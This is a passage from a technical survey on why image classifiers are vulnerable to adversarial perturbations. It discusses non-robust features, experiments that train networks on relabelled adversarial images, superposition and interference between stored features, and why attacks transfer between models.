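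Crawford and colleagues think that fragile patterns had returned. When they used the second network as a filter to build another dataset, the images looked like those in the non-robust dataset. They propose that a robust feature can be made of many useful, non-robust ones, so an image that contains the robust feature also contains the non-robust ones, and ordinary training can use them. If that is right, whether a feature is robust depends on how a network processes an image as well as on what the image contains.

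### Learning the right answer from wrong labels

The more surprising experiment used ordinary adversarial images as training data. Ilyas and colleagues took each training photograph, chose a target class, and added a small perturbation that made a standard network classify the photograph as the target. They then labelled the altered photograph with the target class and trained a new network on the results. For CIFAR-10, they limited the perturbation to a Euclidean length of 0.5, which typically changes each colour value by about two steps on the 0-to-255 scale. To a person, the training set looks like unaltered photographs with wrong labels.

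They chose the targets in two ways. In the random-target set, each photograph got a random target. In the fixed-target set, each photograph's target was the class after its own on the list, so the target was "cat" for every bird and "deer" for every cat. They also ran both versions on restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test photographs with their correct labels.

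| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge, because 118 of the 203 original categories are dogs. Unless the test set was rebalanced, a network could score 58% by recognising only dogs.

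To see why this can work, suppose that real photographs of cats tend to contain a faint texture, and that the original network uses it to recognize them. An attack that makes this network label a photograph of a bird as a cat adds the texture to the photograph. In the random-target set, beaks and wings appear equally often under every label, so they don't help the new network predict the label. The texture appears mainly under "cat", so the new network learns to associate the two. It can then classify real photographs of cats correctly because they tend to contain the same texture. If the attack had instead exploited a quirk of the original network, the new network would have learned a pattern that real cats lack, and it would have failed on real photographs.

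The fixed-target set is a harder test because the visible features point consistently to the wrong answer. A network that learned that birds are "cats" and cats are "deer" would label a real cat a deer. The network Ilyas and colleagues trained gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted one 16.2% of the time. As a control, they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, because attacks on such a network should not carry strongly predictive fragile patterns. A network trained on these images gave the correct label only 5.8% of the time and the shifted one 65.5% of the time.

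They also tested for overfitting to the usual test images. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected by other researchers, the networks trained on the random-target and fixed-target sets scored 55% and 44%. So the perturbations carry information that helps classify images neither network had seen, which overfitting alone cannot explain.

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) removed every photograph of a cat from a relabelled training set of this kind. The trained network could still recognise ordinary photographs of cats. It must have learned to do so from the perturbations added to other animals and objects. Removing the cats also removed the "frog" label, because only the cats had been labelled "frog". The network then tended to call real frogs "trucks", the label given to photographs of frogs in training, so it had learned from the visible content as well as from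 the perturbations.

### Why the wrong labels cancel

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that this kind of learning works in a simplified setting. They considered a network with one hidden layer, trained for a very long time on images that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that no two are much alike. Earlier work had shown that such a network classifies an image $z$ by the sign of

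$$F(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle,$$

where $x_n$ is a training image, $y_n$ is its label, $\lambda_n$ is a positive weight and $\langle x_n, z\rangle$ measures how similar the two images are. The strongest attack of length $\varepsilon$ on this boundary moves every image along the same line, in the direction

$$v = \frac{\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n}{\lVert \sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n \rVert}.$$

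The perturbation looks like noise, but it is a weighted sum of all the training images, each added or subtracted according to its class.

Now give each image a target label $t_n$, perturb it to $x_n + \varepsilon t_n v$, and train a new network on the results. With new weights $\lambda'_n$, its answer has the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} + \varepsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\lVert \sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n \rVert}.$$

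The first part comes from the photographs and their wrong labels. When the targets are random, its terms have random signs and mostly cancel. The second part comes from the perturbations. Each has the same sign as its label, so their product is always $+1$ and the terms add up. For a test image that is slightly similar to all the training images, the second part outgrows the first by a factor of order $\sqrt N$. With enough images, the new network therefore agrees with the original one. The mathematics is the same as for an attack on a long sum, except that the aligned changes accumulate over training examples instead of pixels.

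This explains the random-target result better than the fixed-target one, where the wrong labels are not random and may not cancel. To handle flipped labels, Kumano and colleagues needed an additional assumption about how classifiers use non-robust features. Their proof also doesn't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* extends the result to wide two-layer networks and any data distribution.

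### Leaked features and copied networks

The online journal Distill published several responses to the work in August 2019, with replies from Ilyas and his co-authors. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that a perturbation can also contain a small amount of a robust feature. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. The attack can't change the feature's sign, but in the random-target set it can create a slight correlation between the feature and the new label, and a network can learn from that.

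Goh measured the leak with ten linear features that are provably robust. A linear classifier that used only these features and trained on the random-target set reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, well above chance. When trained on the fixed-target set, it reached 6.8%, below chance. Goh concluded that the random-target result should be interpreted with caution and that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-target result. The 43.7% accuracy from the fixed-target set is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% from the random-target set.

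Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network might be copying the old one, which is called distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the result holds across different network designs, so the new network can't be copying weights. They accept that it could be copying features, and say this is their own hypothesis. A copied feature would help with new photographs only if it was already predictive, and distillation doesn't explain why it was predictive.

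### Attacks that carry no useful pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using predictive patterns. He trained eleven networks of the same design from different random starting points and attacked one of them. His attack pushed that network towards a chosen wrong class while keeping the other ten on the correct answer. This should filter out any patterns the networks share and leave only the quirks of the one attacked.

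With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the new attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on the network it was made for. On a newly trained network, it produced the target class 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these perturbations. The resulting network gave ordinary photographs their correct label 2.5% of the time and the shifted label 75.9% of the time, so it had learned from the visible content alone.

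He also ran controls with standard attacks. Under the per-pixel limit, the new network gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4% of the time. With a Euclidean limit of 2.5, five times the original budget, it gave the correct label 33.2% of the time and the shifted label 27.3% of the time. Fragile patterns were clearly present in both cases, but unlike in the original experiment, the network did not always rely on them more than on visible ones. Which patterns it relies on more seems to depend on the details of the attack and training.

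Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile pattern in the data. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple linear classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A deep network was also robust after a single pass through the data. Once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 could fool it on almost every test image. This is the kind of overfitting that Tanay and Griffin described, in a modern network.

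Engstrom and colleagues accepted all of this. They claimed that fixing bugs will not be enough, because a network without bugs would still rely on fragile patterns. They said they had never meant that every adversarial example comes from useful features, or that the dataset is the only cause. They also saw support for their explanation of why attacks transfer between models. Of the five network designs they had trained on the fixed-target set, those that learned most from it were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they don't transfer and networks learn nothing from them.

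Crawford and colleagues (2026) estimated how often real attacks use each route by training four extra copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starts. If an adversarial image hardly changes the copies' average output, they class it as a bug in the one network under attack. When each pixel value could change by at most 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks counted as bugs under their loosest threshold. This fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs seem to need smaller changes, but a standard attack with a larger limit nearly always changes patterns that all the copies use.

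Agreement among copies is an indirect measure, because networks of the same design might share a quirk that predicts nothing. Two further results reduce this concern. Crawford and colleagues repeated both mislabelled-data experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4% with ordinary attacks, but 11.3% and 7.8% with attacks built not to transfer. When they also applied the slight crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label 95% of the time and non-transferable ones 4%.

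### How real are the patterns?

Li and colleagues objected that a pattern can predict labels without being real in any deeper sense. They compared it to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that a network has learned to associate with a class. They argued that a real feature should also help a network that learns without labels. They tested three ways of learning without labels: contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered copies of an image similar representations; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes noise. They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal representations.

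Li and colleagues scored each dataset by the accuracy a training method reached with it, relative to the accuracy the same method reached with natural images. Across the three methods and ordinary supervised training, the lowest score was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. Attacks transferred well between networks of different designs when both were trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks shared a design. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

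This narrows the hypothesis more than it refutes it. The additive account requires weak terms that raise a classifier's accuracy, and a texture that predicts "cat" can do that even if it is useless for filling in a missing patch. But if any learner would find these patterns in the data, attacks should transfer between training methods much better than they do. The training objective evidently helps determine which fragile patterns a network learns. Findings about image classifiers may therefore not carry over to language models, which mostly learn by predicting text without human labels.

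The patterns also occur outside CIFAR-10. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images. On tissue slides, a network trained only on relabelled adversarial images reached 59.2% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays, the accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not use fixed targets, so leaked robust features could account for part of this accuracy.

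When Mouton and colleagues blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the test images, the same networks' accuracy fell to only slightly above chance on most of the datasets. Networks trained on the original images, which can use every feature, also dropped sharply, to 24.9% on the tissue slides. So the patterns predict the label in images made in the same way as the training images, but often stop predicting it when the images change. They can also cause errors on unmodified images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies test images of this kind on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features.

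### Fragile patterns need not be many or small

None of these experiments measures how many patterns there are. Suppose a classifier uses just two measurements. In one class they average 1 and 0.02, and in the other −1 and −0.02. The first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second of 0.01. The best classifier computes its log-odds by adding a contribution from each measurement, typically 2 from the first and 8 from the second, for a total of 10. An attacker who shifts the second measurement by 0.04 changes its contribution from 8 to −8 and the total to −6. Shifting the first by the same amount would change the total by only 0.08.

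This classifier has only one fragile feature, which supplies four fifths of the margin, yet it would pass the fixed-target test. If we perturb every example in this way, swap the labels and train a new classifier, the new classifier will learn the right rule for the second measurement and the wrong rule for the first. On ordinary data, its typical score is 8 − 2 = 6 in favour of the correct class, and it is right about 91% of the time. High accuracy on ordinary data after training on mislabelled adversarial images therefore shows that fragile, predictive patterns exist, but one such pattern could produce the same accuracy as ten thousand.

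The definition of a feature doesn't help with counting features either, since a feature may be any function of the image, including a sum of other features. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, each of the 10,000 weak features has a usefulness of 0.03, but their average, rescaled to variance 1, is a single feature with a usefulness of 0.95. The same classifier can be described as using the 10,000 features or just the one. Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data and differs only on the perturbed inputs.

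Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) shows how differently such features can be put together. For a linear feature with weights $a$, robust usefulness under a Euclidean limit has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{\sigma_a},$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of $a \cdot x$ over the data. A feature is fragile if the images barely vary along its direction, since a small push then counts for a lot. Goh split the frogs and trucks of CIFAR-10 into directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The directions for fine detail were less robust and also less useful, and no single direction was both fragile and very useful.

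Goh then added together all the directions below a chosen level of robustness, giving each the sign of its correlation with the label. The sum was useful and non-robust. This shows that CIFAR-10 can contain the kind of feature the additive account describes, in which many weak parts become predictive only in combination. It does not show whether a deep network uses such a feature.

Goh's other construction mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. For example, the mixture could be 0.6 times a robust feature with usefulness 0.9, plus 0.8 times pure noise that a tiny change to the image can shift by 1. Its usefulness is 0.54 and falls to −0.26 under attack, so it counts as useful and non-robust even though its fragile part predicts nothing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the fixed-target experiment rules this out as the main explanation. If most non-robust features were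 such mixtures, an attack would reverse only the noise, the robust part would still indicate the original class, and a network trained on the results would learn the wrong labels. Goh agreed that the experiment distinguishes these mixtures from fragile features that are predictive in themselves, but noted that no existing definition does.

The evidence for the size claim is therefore indirect, consisting of Goh's sum of weak directions and the suggestion by Crawford and colleagues that robust features contain many non-robust ones. Counting the contributions requires a fixed way of dividing the network into terms. The last hidden layer provides one, but the designer chooses how many units it has. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) provides another. It approximates a trained network with a kernel method, which classifies an image by its similarity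 to the training images, and splits the kernel into features, some of which are useful but not robust. Researchers could measure how much each feature adds to the margin, but the result would describe the approximation and might not hold for the network itself.

The experiments partly support the attack claim. They show that standard attacks with a moderate budget shift predictive patterns towards the target class, because otherwise the fixed-target networks would have learned nothing. They don't show how many patterns shift at once. Attacks that use no real pattern don't count against the additive account, because it doesn't require its terms to be predictive. For example, the two-spheres network of Gilmer and colleagues was vulnerable because training errors added up.

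These experiments give the least support to the claim that the contributions are independent. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones and respond to the same patterns in the images. An attacker who shifts one such feature may be disturbing part of a larger detector, in which case the terms in the sum don't each respond to a separate pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to networks storing features in overlapping directions.

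## Do attacks exploit overlap between stored features?

Non-robust features are patterns in the data, but a network can also be vulnerable to attack because of how it stores what it has learned. A layer of 512 numbers may have to represent thousands of features. The features must share those numbers, so changing one feature also changes others.

### Storing more features than dimensions

We can treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. If a network represents each feature as a direction in that space, it can represent all the active features at once by adding their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. Later layers read a feature back by measuring how far the point lies along its direction. When two directions are at right angles, changing one feature doesn't affect the reading of the other. But a space of $d$ dimensions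 has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another.

Many more directions fit if they only have to be nearly at right angles, and their number grows exponentially with $d$. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. In superposition, a model uses such directions to store more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap somewhat. Stevinson and colleagues point out that common models can hardly avoid this. ResNet-18, an image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for over 128,000 tokens from 4,096.

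Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, when features are sparse, meaning that most inputs lack them. They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and recover them. When every input contained all five features, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon. A linear network never learned superposition. It required a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because this filters out many of the small false readings that overlap causes.

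### The interference sum

Give each feature $i$ a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and an activation $a_i$. The layer's activations are then

$$h = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + \dots + a_Mv_M.$$

To read feature $j$, a later layer multiplies $h$ by $v_j$. Since $v_j \cdot v_j = 1$, the result is

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The readout is the feature's own activation plus every other activation multiplied by its overlap with feature $j$. This second part is the interference.

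The linear argument also applies to stored features, with overlaps in place of weights. Suppose that 100 other features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. An ordinary input might activate three of them. At activations of 0.05, those three add 0.015 to the target's readout, and even at the full activation of 1, they add only 0.3. An attacker who raises the activations of all 100 by 0.05 adds 0.5 without changing the target feature itself.

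A network can learn a negative bias that blocks ordinary interference. If it subtracts 0.3 from the readout before the ReLU, three fully active neighbours no longer have any effect. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* notes that this works only while interference stays within its usual range. The attacker's interference is 0.5, so 0.2 remains after the subtraction.

How much overlap helps an attacker depends on how the change is limited. If no feature may change by more than 0.05, overlap increases the maximum an attacker can add to the readout from 0.05 to 0.55. Under a Euclidean limit, the gain is much smaller. Raising 100 features by 0.05 each is a change of Euclidean length 0.5, and it adds 0.5 to the readout, the same as raising the target feature alone by 0.5. The best mixture of the two with the same length adds 0.71, which is 41% more.

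### Vulnerability grows with overlap in toy models

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with changes of up to a tenth of the average input's Euclidean length. Gradient descent was poor at finding attacks because, on very sparse inputs, the output neurons were at zero 99% of the time and had no gradient. They instead calculated the strongest attack on each feature and kept the most damaging one. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without superposition, closely tracking the number of stored features per dimension.

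The reason may be geometric. If $M$ feature directions of length 1 are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, the squared overlaps of any one direction with all of them, itself included, add up to $M/d$. The best Euclidean attack on one readout therefore moves it $\sqrt{M/d}$ times as far as it would without overlap, so the squared error in that readout is proportional to $M/d$, the number of features per dimension.

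More training data would not remove this weakness, because the best network of a given size still uses superposition even with unlimited sparse data. By contrast, Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries came from overfitting, and Gilmer and colleagues' two-spheres network became robust once it had unlimited training data.

Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of this applies to real networks. They noted that the idea could explain why robust models are less accurate, since a network would have to store fewer features to avoid overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) found that adversarial training drops the features with the most harmful interference in toy networks of the same kind. A weakness of the original experiment is that the researchers increased superposition by making the inputs sparser, so the data changed along with the amount of overlap.

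### The best attack on a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task that let them control the overlap directly. Each input contains several numbers for each of $k$ classes, and the correct label is the class whose numbers have the largest total. A network first compresses the input $x$ into $m$ numbers, $h = W_e x$, and then computes a score for each class, $z = W_d h$. When $m$ is smaller than $k$, the class directions have to overlap, but the networks still reached over 95% accuracy.

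The correct answer in this task can be recomputed after any change to the input, whereas with photographs, researchers normally assume that a small change doesn't affect the true label. An attack on this task counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct answer.

Let $w_s$ and $w_t$ be the directions along which the network reads the source class and the target class. Changing the input by $\delta$ raises the target's score relative to the source's by $(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e\delta$. For a given Euclidean length, this is largest when

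$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s).$$

Each input number $i$ has its own direction $v_i$ in the compressed space, so the best change to it is proportional to $v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$. In the trained networks, each input number's direction nearly matched the direction along which the network read its class. If all the class directions are at right angles, the attack changes only the evidence for the source and target classes, but if they overlap, it changes the evidence for other classes too.

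An example in the paper has three classes in two dimensions, with one input number per class. Class 1 has the direction $(1, 0)$ and class 2 has $(0, 1)$. If class 3 has the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change class 3's input. If class 3 has the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, the attack changes the inputs for classes 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions −1, 1 and −1.41. The largest change is then to the input for class 3, which is neither the source nor the target, and the attack moves the margin 41% further than in the first arrangement.

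To test the formula, the researchers ran projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient while staying within the budget. The cosine similarity between its attacks and the predicted ones was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. It was zero for random directions. Adding a ReLU to the output made no difference in the two larger cases. Attacks that do not use the network's exact gradients matched the predictions less closely. With 90 classes, a method that estimates the gradient by trial and error reached 0.79, and a random search reached 0.55.

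These similarities are weaker evidence than they look, because the formula gives the gradient of a linear network's margin whether or not any directions overlap. A gradient-based attack on such a network should find something close to that gradient in either case. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability. To establish that, we need to see what happens when the overlap changes.

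### Removing the overlap

When $m$ equals $k$, the network has a dimension for every class and learns directions at right angles to each other. Stevinson and colleagues attacked this network 1,000 times and never succeeded, at any budget they tried. The attacks failed because the network can add up the evidence for each class exactly. An attacker can change its answer only by making another class's total the largest, which also changes the correct answer.

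The researchers also varied the number of classes per dimension. The table gives accuracy under attacks of Euclidean length 0.2.

| Size of the bottleneck | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy falls along each row, but the number of classes also rises, which could by itself make the task more fragile. However, a network with eight classes in two dimensions gets 11.1% right under attack, while one with ten classes in five dimensions gets 87.2%, so the number of classes cannot explain most of the difference.

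In a further test, they forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula requires. Together with the failed attacks on uncompressed networks, this is strong evidence that overlap can cause vulnerability in this task. However, this task has no other obvious source of error, while an image classifier has many, such as limited training data and fragile patterns that predict the label. Giving the classifier more dimensions would not remove them.

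### Why attacks carry over to other models

According to *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016), Szegedy and colleagues found that attacks carry over even between networks with different designs and between networks trained on separate parts of the data. Overlap between stored features could explain this, because if two networks arrange their features in the same way, the same change to an input causes the same interference in both.

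Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which inputs tend to be active together. Networks learn to keep features that often occur together from interfering with each other, so correlations in the data restrict how they can arrange the features. The researchers trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data, with seven classes in two dimensions:

- With independent inputs, the arrangements varied widely, and 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another.
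- When classes were active in pairs, the arrangements were more alike, and 33% transferred.
- When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together, the arrangements were almost identical, and 98% transferred.

Rotating a network's whole arrangement makes no difference, because the overlaps stay the same.

This result is consistent with both shared geometry and a simpler explanation, that the networks compute the same function. In the toy network, the score for class $c$ is $\sum_i (w_c \cdot v_i)\,x_i$, so the overlaps between directions completely determine what the network computes. Two networks with the same overlaps therefore compute the same function, and any attack on one must work on the other.

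*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves that attacks on the input transfer perfectly between networks that compute the same function, even if their features overlap differently. In the proof, a network computes its output as $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation. Stretching or skewing that representation with an invertible matrix changes the overlaps, but adjusting $w$ to compensate keeps every output the same. An attack that edits the internal representation directly usually does not transfer. If the second network's representation is a random rotation of the first's, the average size of the attack's effect is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the original, where $H$ is the number of dimensions. For 512 dimensions that is 3.5%, and the effect is as likely to help the right answer as to hurt it.

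The same pattern appeared in ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. Changes to the images fooled new networks about as often as the attacked networks, or slightly less often. Changes to the internal activations fooled the attacked network but rarely a new one, apart from some changes to the first layer. The smallest limit on these changes was 0.25 per value, much larger than the usual 8/255, so the experiment provides little evidence about invisible attacks.

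Shared geometry therefore isn't necessary for transfer, but it may still help explain why separately trained networks make the same mistakes. All the toy networks were over 95% accurate, so they mostly agreed on ordinary inputs. They made the same errors on unusual inputs only when correlations in the data had pushed them towards the same arrangement. Attacks on the networks trained on independent inputs resemble the quirks that Nakkiran exploited, which were specific to one network and did not transfer.

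Interference is also compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' finding that networks can learn from adversarial perturbations. In the bottleneck task, the best attack normally raises the evidence for the target class while also changing the evidence for other classes. The perturbation therefore contains real evidence for the target class, which another network could learn from.

### Overlap in image classifiers

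To see whether attacks on real images follow the same geometry, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as patches, with a bottleneck of $m$ numbers just before the final scores. They then attacked each network and compared two lists. The first estimated how much the attack would change each class's score, using the network's gradients at the original image. The second gave the side effects that the overlaps predict, $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$ for each class $c$. They left out the source and target classes because including them would have made the lists agree automatically.

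In one case, an attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the lists was 0.89 with a bottleneck of two numbers and 0.16 with a bottleneck of ten. The correlation also fell as the bottleneck widened on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 numbers to 0.34 with 100.

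Two other network designs gave similar results. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 kept at least 94% accuracy at every width, so the trend does not depend on the poor accuracy of narrow vision transformers. The overlaps were also similar in networks trained from different starting points. But networks that started from a vision transformer already trained on millions of other images reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and arranged the classes in a random order. Measuring how well attacks transfer between such networks would be a good test of the geometric explanation.

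Some of the correlation follows from the design. If ten scores depend on only two numbers, they can't move independently, so pushing the network towards "car" has to change most of the other scores too. The correlation shows that an attack has predictable side effects on other classes, but not that those side effects make the attack easier.

### Wide models are just as easy to attack

If overlap at the bottleneck were the main cause of vulnerability, widening the bottleneck should make the network harder to fool. A table in an appendix to the same paper lists the CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy under attack and the average size of the overlap between class directions. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 2/255.

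| Numbers in the bottleneck | Average overlap | Correlation | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlap falls by four fifths, but accuracy under attack hardly changes. The wide networks lose a slightly larger share of their correct answers. Under attack, the narrowest network keeps about 20% of its correct answers and the widest keeps about 15%.

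Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that compression does not simply make a network worse at everything. As the bottleneck widened, accuracy on images with blur, noise and other ordinary damage rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, while accuracy under attack stayed low. The figures support that conclusion, but they also show that overlap between the class directions does not determine how vulnerable these networks are. However, the attack defeats all four networks so thoroughly that it might hide a real difference between them. Measuring the smallest change that makes each network misclassify an image would settle this.

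Geometry explains the drop in the correlation. Spreading ten class directions as evenly as possible gives every pair a cosine similarity of −1/9, about −0.11, and the overlaps in the widest networks averaged 0.12 in size. When all the overlaps are equal, $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$ is zero for every class other than the source and target. The geometry then predicts no side effects, which leaves almost no variation to correlate. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) reports this even arrangement in ordinary image classifiers that are easy to attack.

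Ordinary training seems to produce networks more like the wide ones. Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers without a bottleneck, using different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With the weight decay from their main experiments, 29 dimensions held 95% of the variation in the final representation, more than enough for ten classes, and the correlation was 0.14. With twenty times as much weight decay, the representation shrank to six dimensions and the correlation rose to 0.79. Heavy weight decay can therefore create overlap without a built-in bottleneck, but a typical network may not have much overlap at the last layer.

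The researchers claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. They expect it to matter most when a network is short of capacity. In the wide networks, superposition seems to be a secondary cause, at least in the form of overlap between classes.

### What else could make the wide models vulnerable?

Earlier layers may still have a lot of overlap. A network needs features for textures, edges and parts of objects as well as for classes, and these could interfere long before the bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues did a preliminary test on a larger vision transformer, using sparse autoencoders that describe 768 activations with a dictionary of 49,152 features. For images on which an attack had succeeded, they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. If the attack worked through something the dictionary leaves out, this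 should have restored the right answers. It restored only 1% to 2% of them in the three earlier layers tested, and 11% in the last. The reconstruction therefore mostly preserves the harmful change, but the test does not show whether overlap caused that change or how many features it involved.

A network can also be vulnerable to attack when its features don't overlap. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, studied data with two classes, each made up of several clusters, where every cluster has its own feature at right angles to the rest. They proved that gradient descent, the usual training method, leads a simple network to add up all the features of a class in each neuron instead of detecting them separately. The resulting network is almost perfectly accurate but easy to attack.

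Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, and an input has one feature at full strength. The neurons for the correct class read 1 and those for the other class read 0. An attacker lowers all 50 features of the correct class by slightly more than 1% of full strength and raises the other 50 by the same amount. The readings become just under 0.5 and just over 0.5, so the network's answer changes. The attack's Euclidean length is about a tenth of a full-strength feature's. The halfway point between two clusters is about seven times as far from the input, so a network that detected each cluster separately could be far more robust.

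This is a clear example of the additive account, with a hundred small, independent shifts and plenty of spare dimensions. The proof requires unrealistically many dimensions, roughly the tenth power of the number of clusters. But Li and colleagues found supporting evidence in real images. They divided CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five, then trained some networks on the two group labels and others on all ten class labels. The networks trained on ten labels were more robust to attack when both had to choose between the two groups. The wide vision transformers could be averaging over different kinds of truck or bird within each class, but nobody has checked.

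Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) explain the danger of compression differently in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. A layer stretches some directions in its input more than others. If a layer is easy to compress, a few directions account for most of the stretching, and they argue that an attacker can exploit these because an attack aligned with one of them grows as it passes through. Stevinson and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, reply that the number of dimensions does not determine the attack, as their three-class example shows. The explanations are compatible, because the stretching determines how much an attack grows and the overlaps determine which inputs it should change.

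### Are the overlaps many and small?

The interference sum has the form the additive account needs, but the experiments support it best when the terms are few and large. With ten classes in two dimensions, the average overlap is 0.61, and an attack on the bottleneck changes just two numbers. The widest CIFAR-100 networks are closer to the additive picture, with 100 classes and an average overlap of 0.06, but their geometry predicts side effects much less well. Even there, the researchers measured overlap only between classes. The thousands of smaller features in earlier layers are a better place to look for many weak terms.

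The toy networks are also easier to attack than real ones. Their inputs are the features themselves, or direct evidence for them, so an attacker can raise 100 features at will. An attacker on an image classifier has to change pixels, and there may be no small change that raises the right 100 features together. Shi and colleagues conclude that how common this mechanism is in deep networks remains unresolved.

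Overlap complicates the claim that contributions are independent but does not refute it. Changing one feature's activation changes the readouts of many other features, but each term in the interference sum, $a_i(v_j \cdot v_i)$, depends only on the activation of feature $i$, because the overlaps are fixed after training. Within a linear layer, the effects of changes to different features' activations add exactly.

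The thresholds that suppress interference change this, because they can block two small changes made separately but not the same changes made together. In the earlier example, raising 50 of the 100 features by 0.05 adds 0.25 to the target's readout, which the threshold of 0.3 blocks. The same is true of raising only the other 50. Raising all 100 adds 0.5, which exceeds the threshold by 0.2, and that excess gets through. A test that measured the two changes separately would therefore underestimate their combined effect.

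## Does training for robustness remove the weak contributions?

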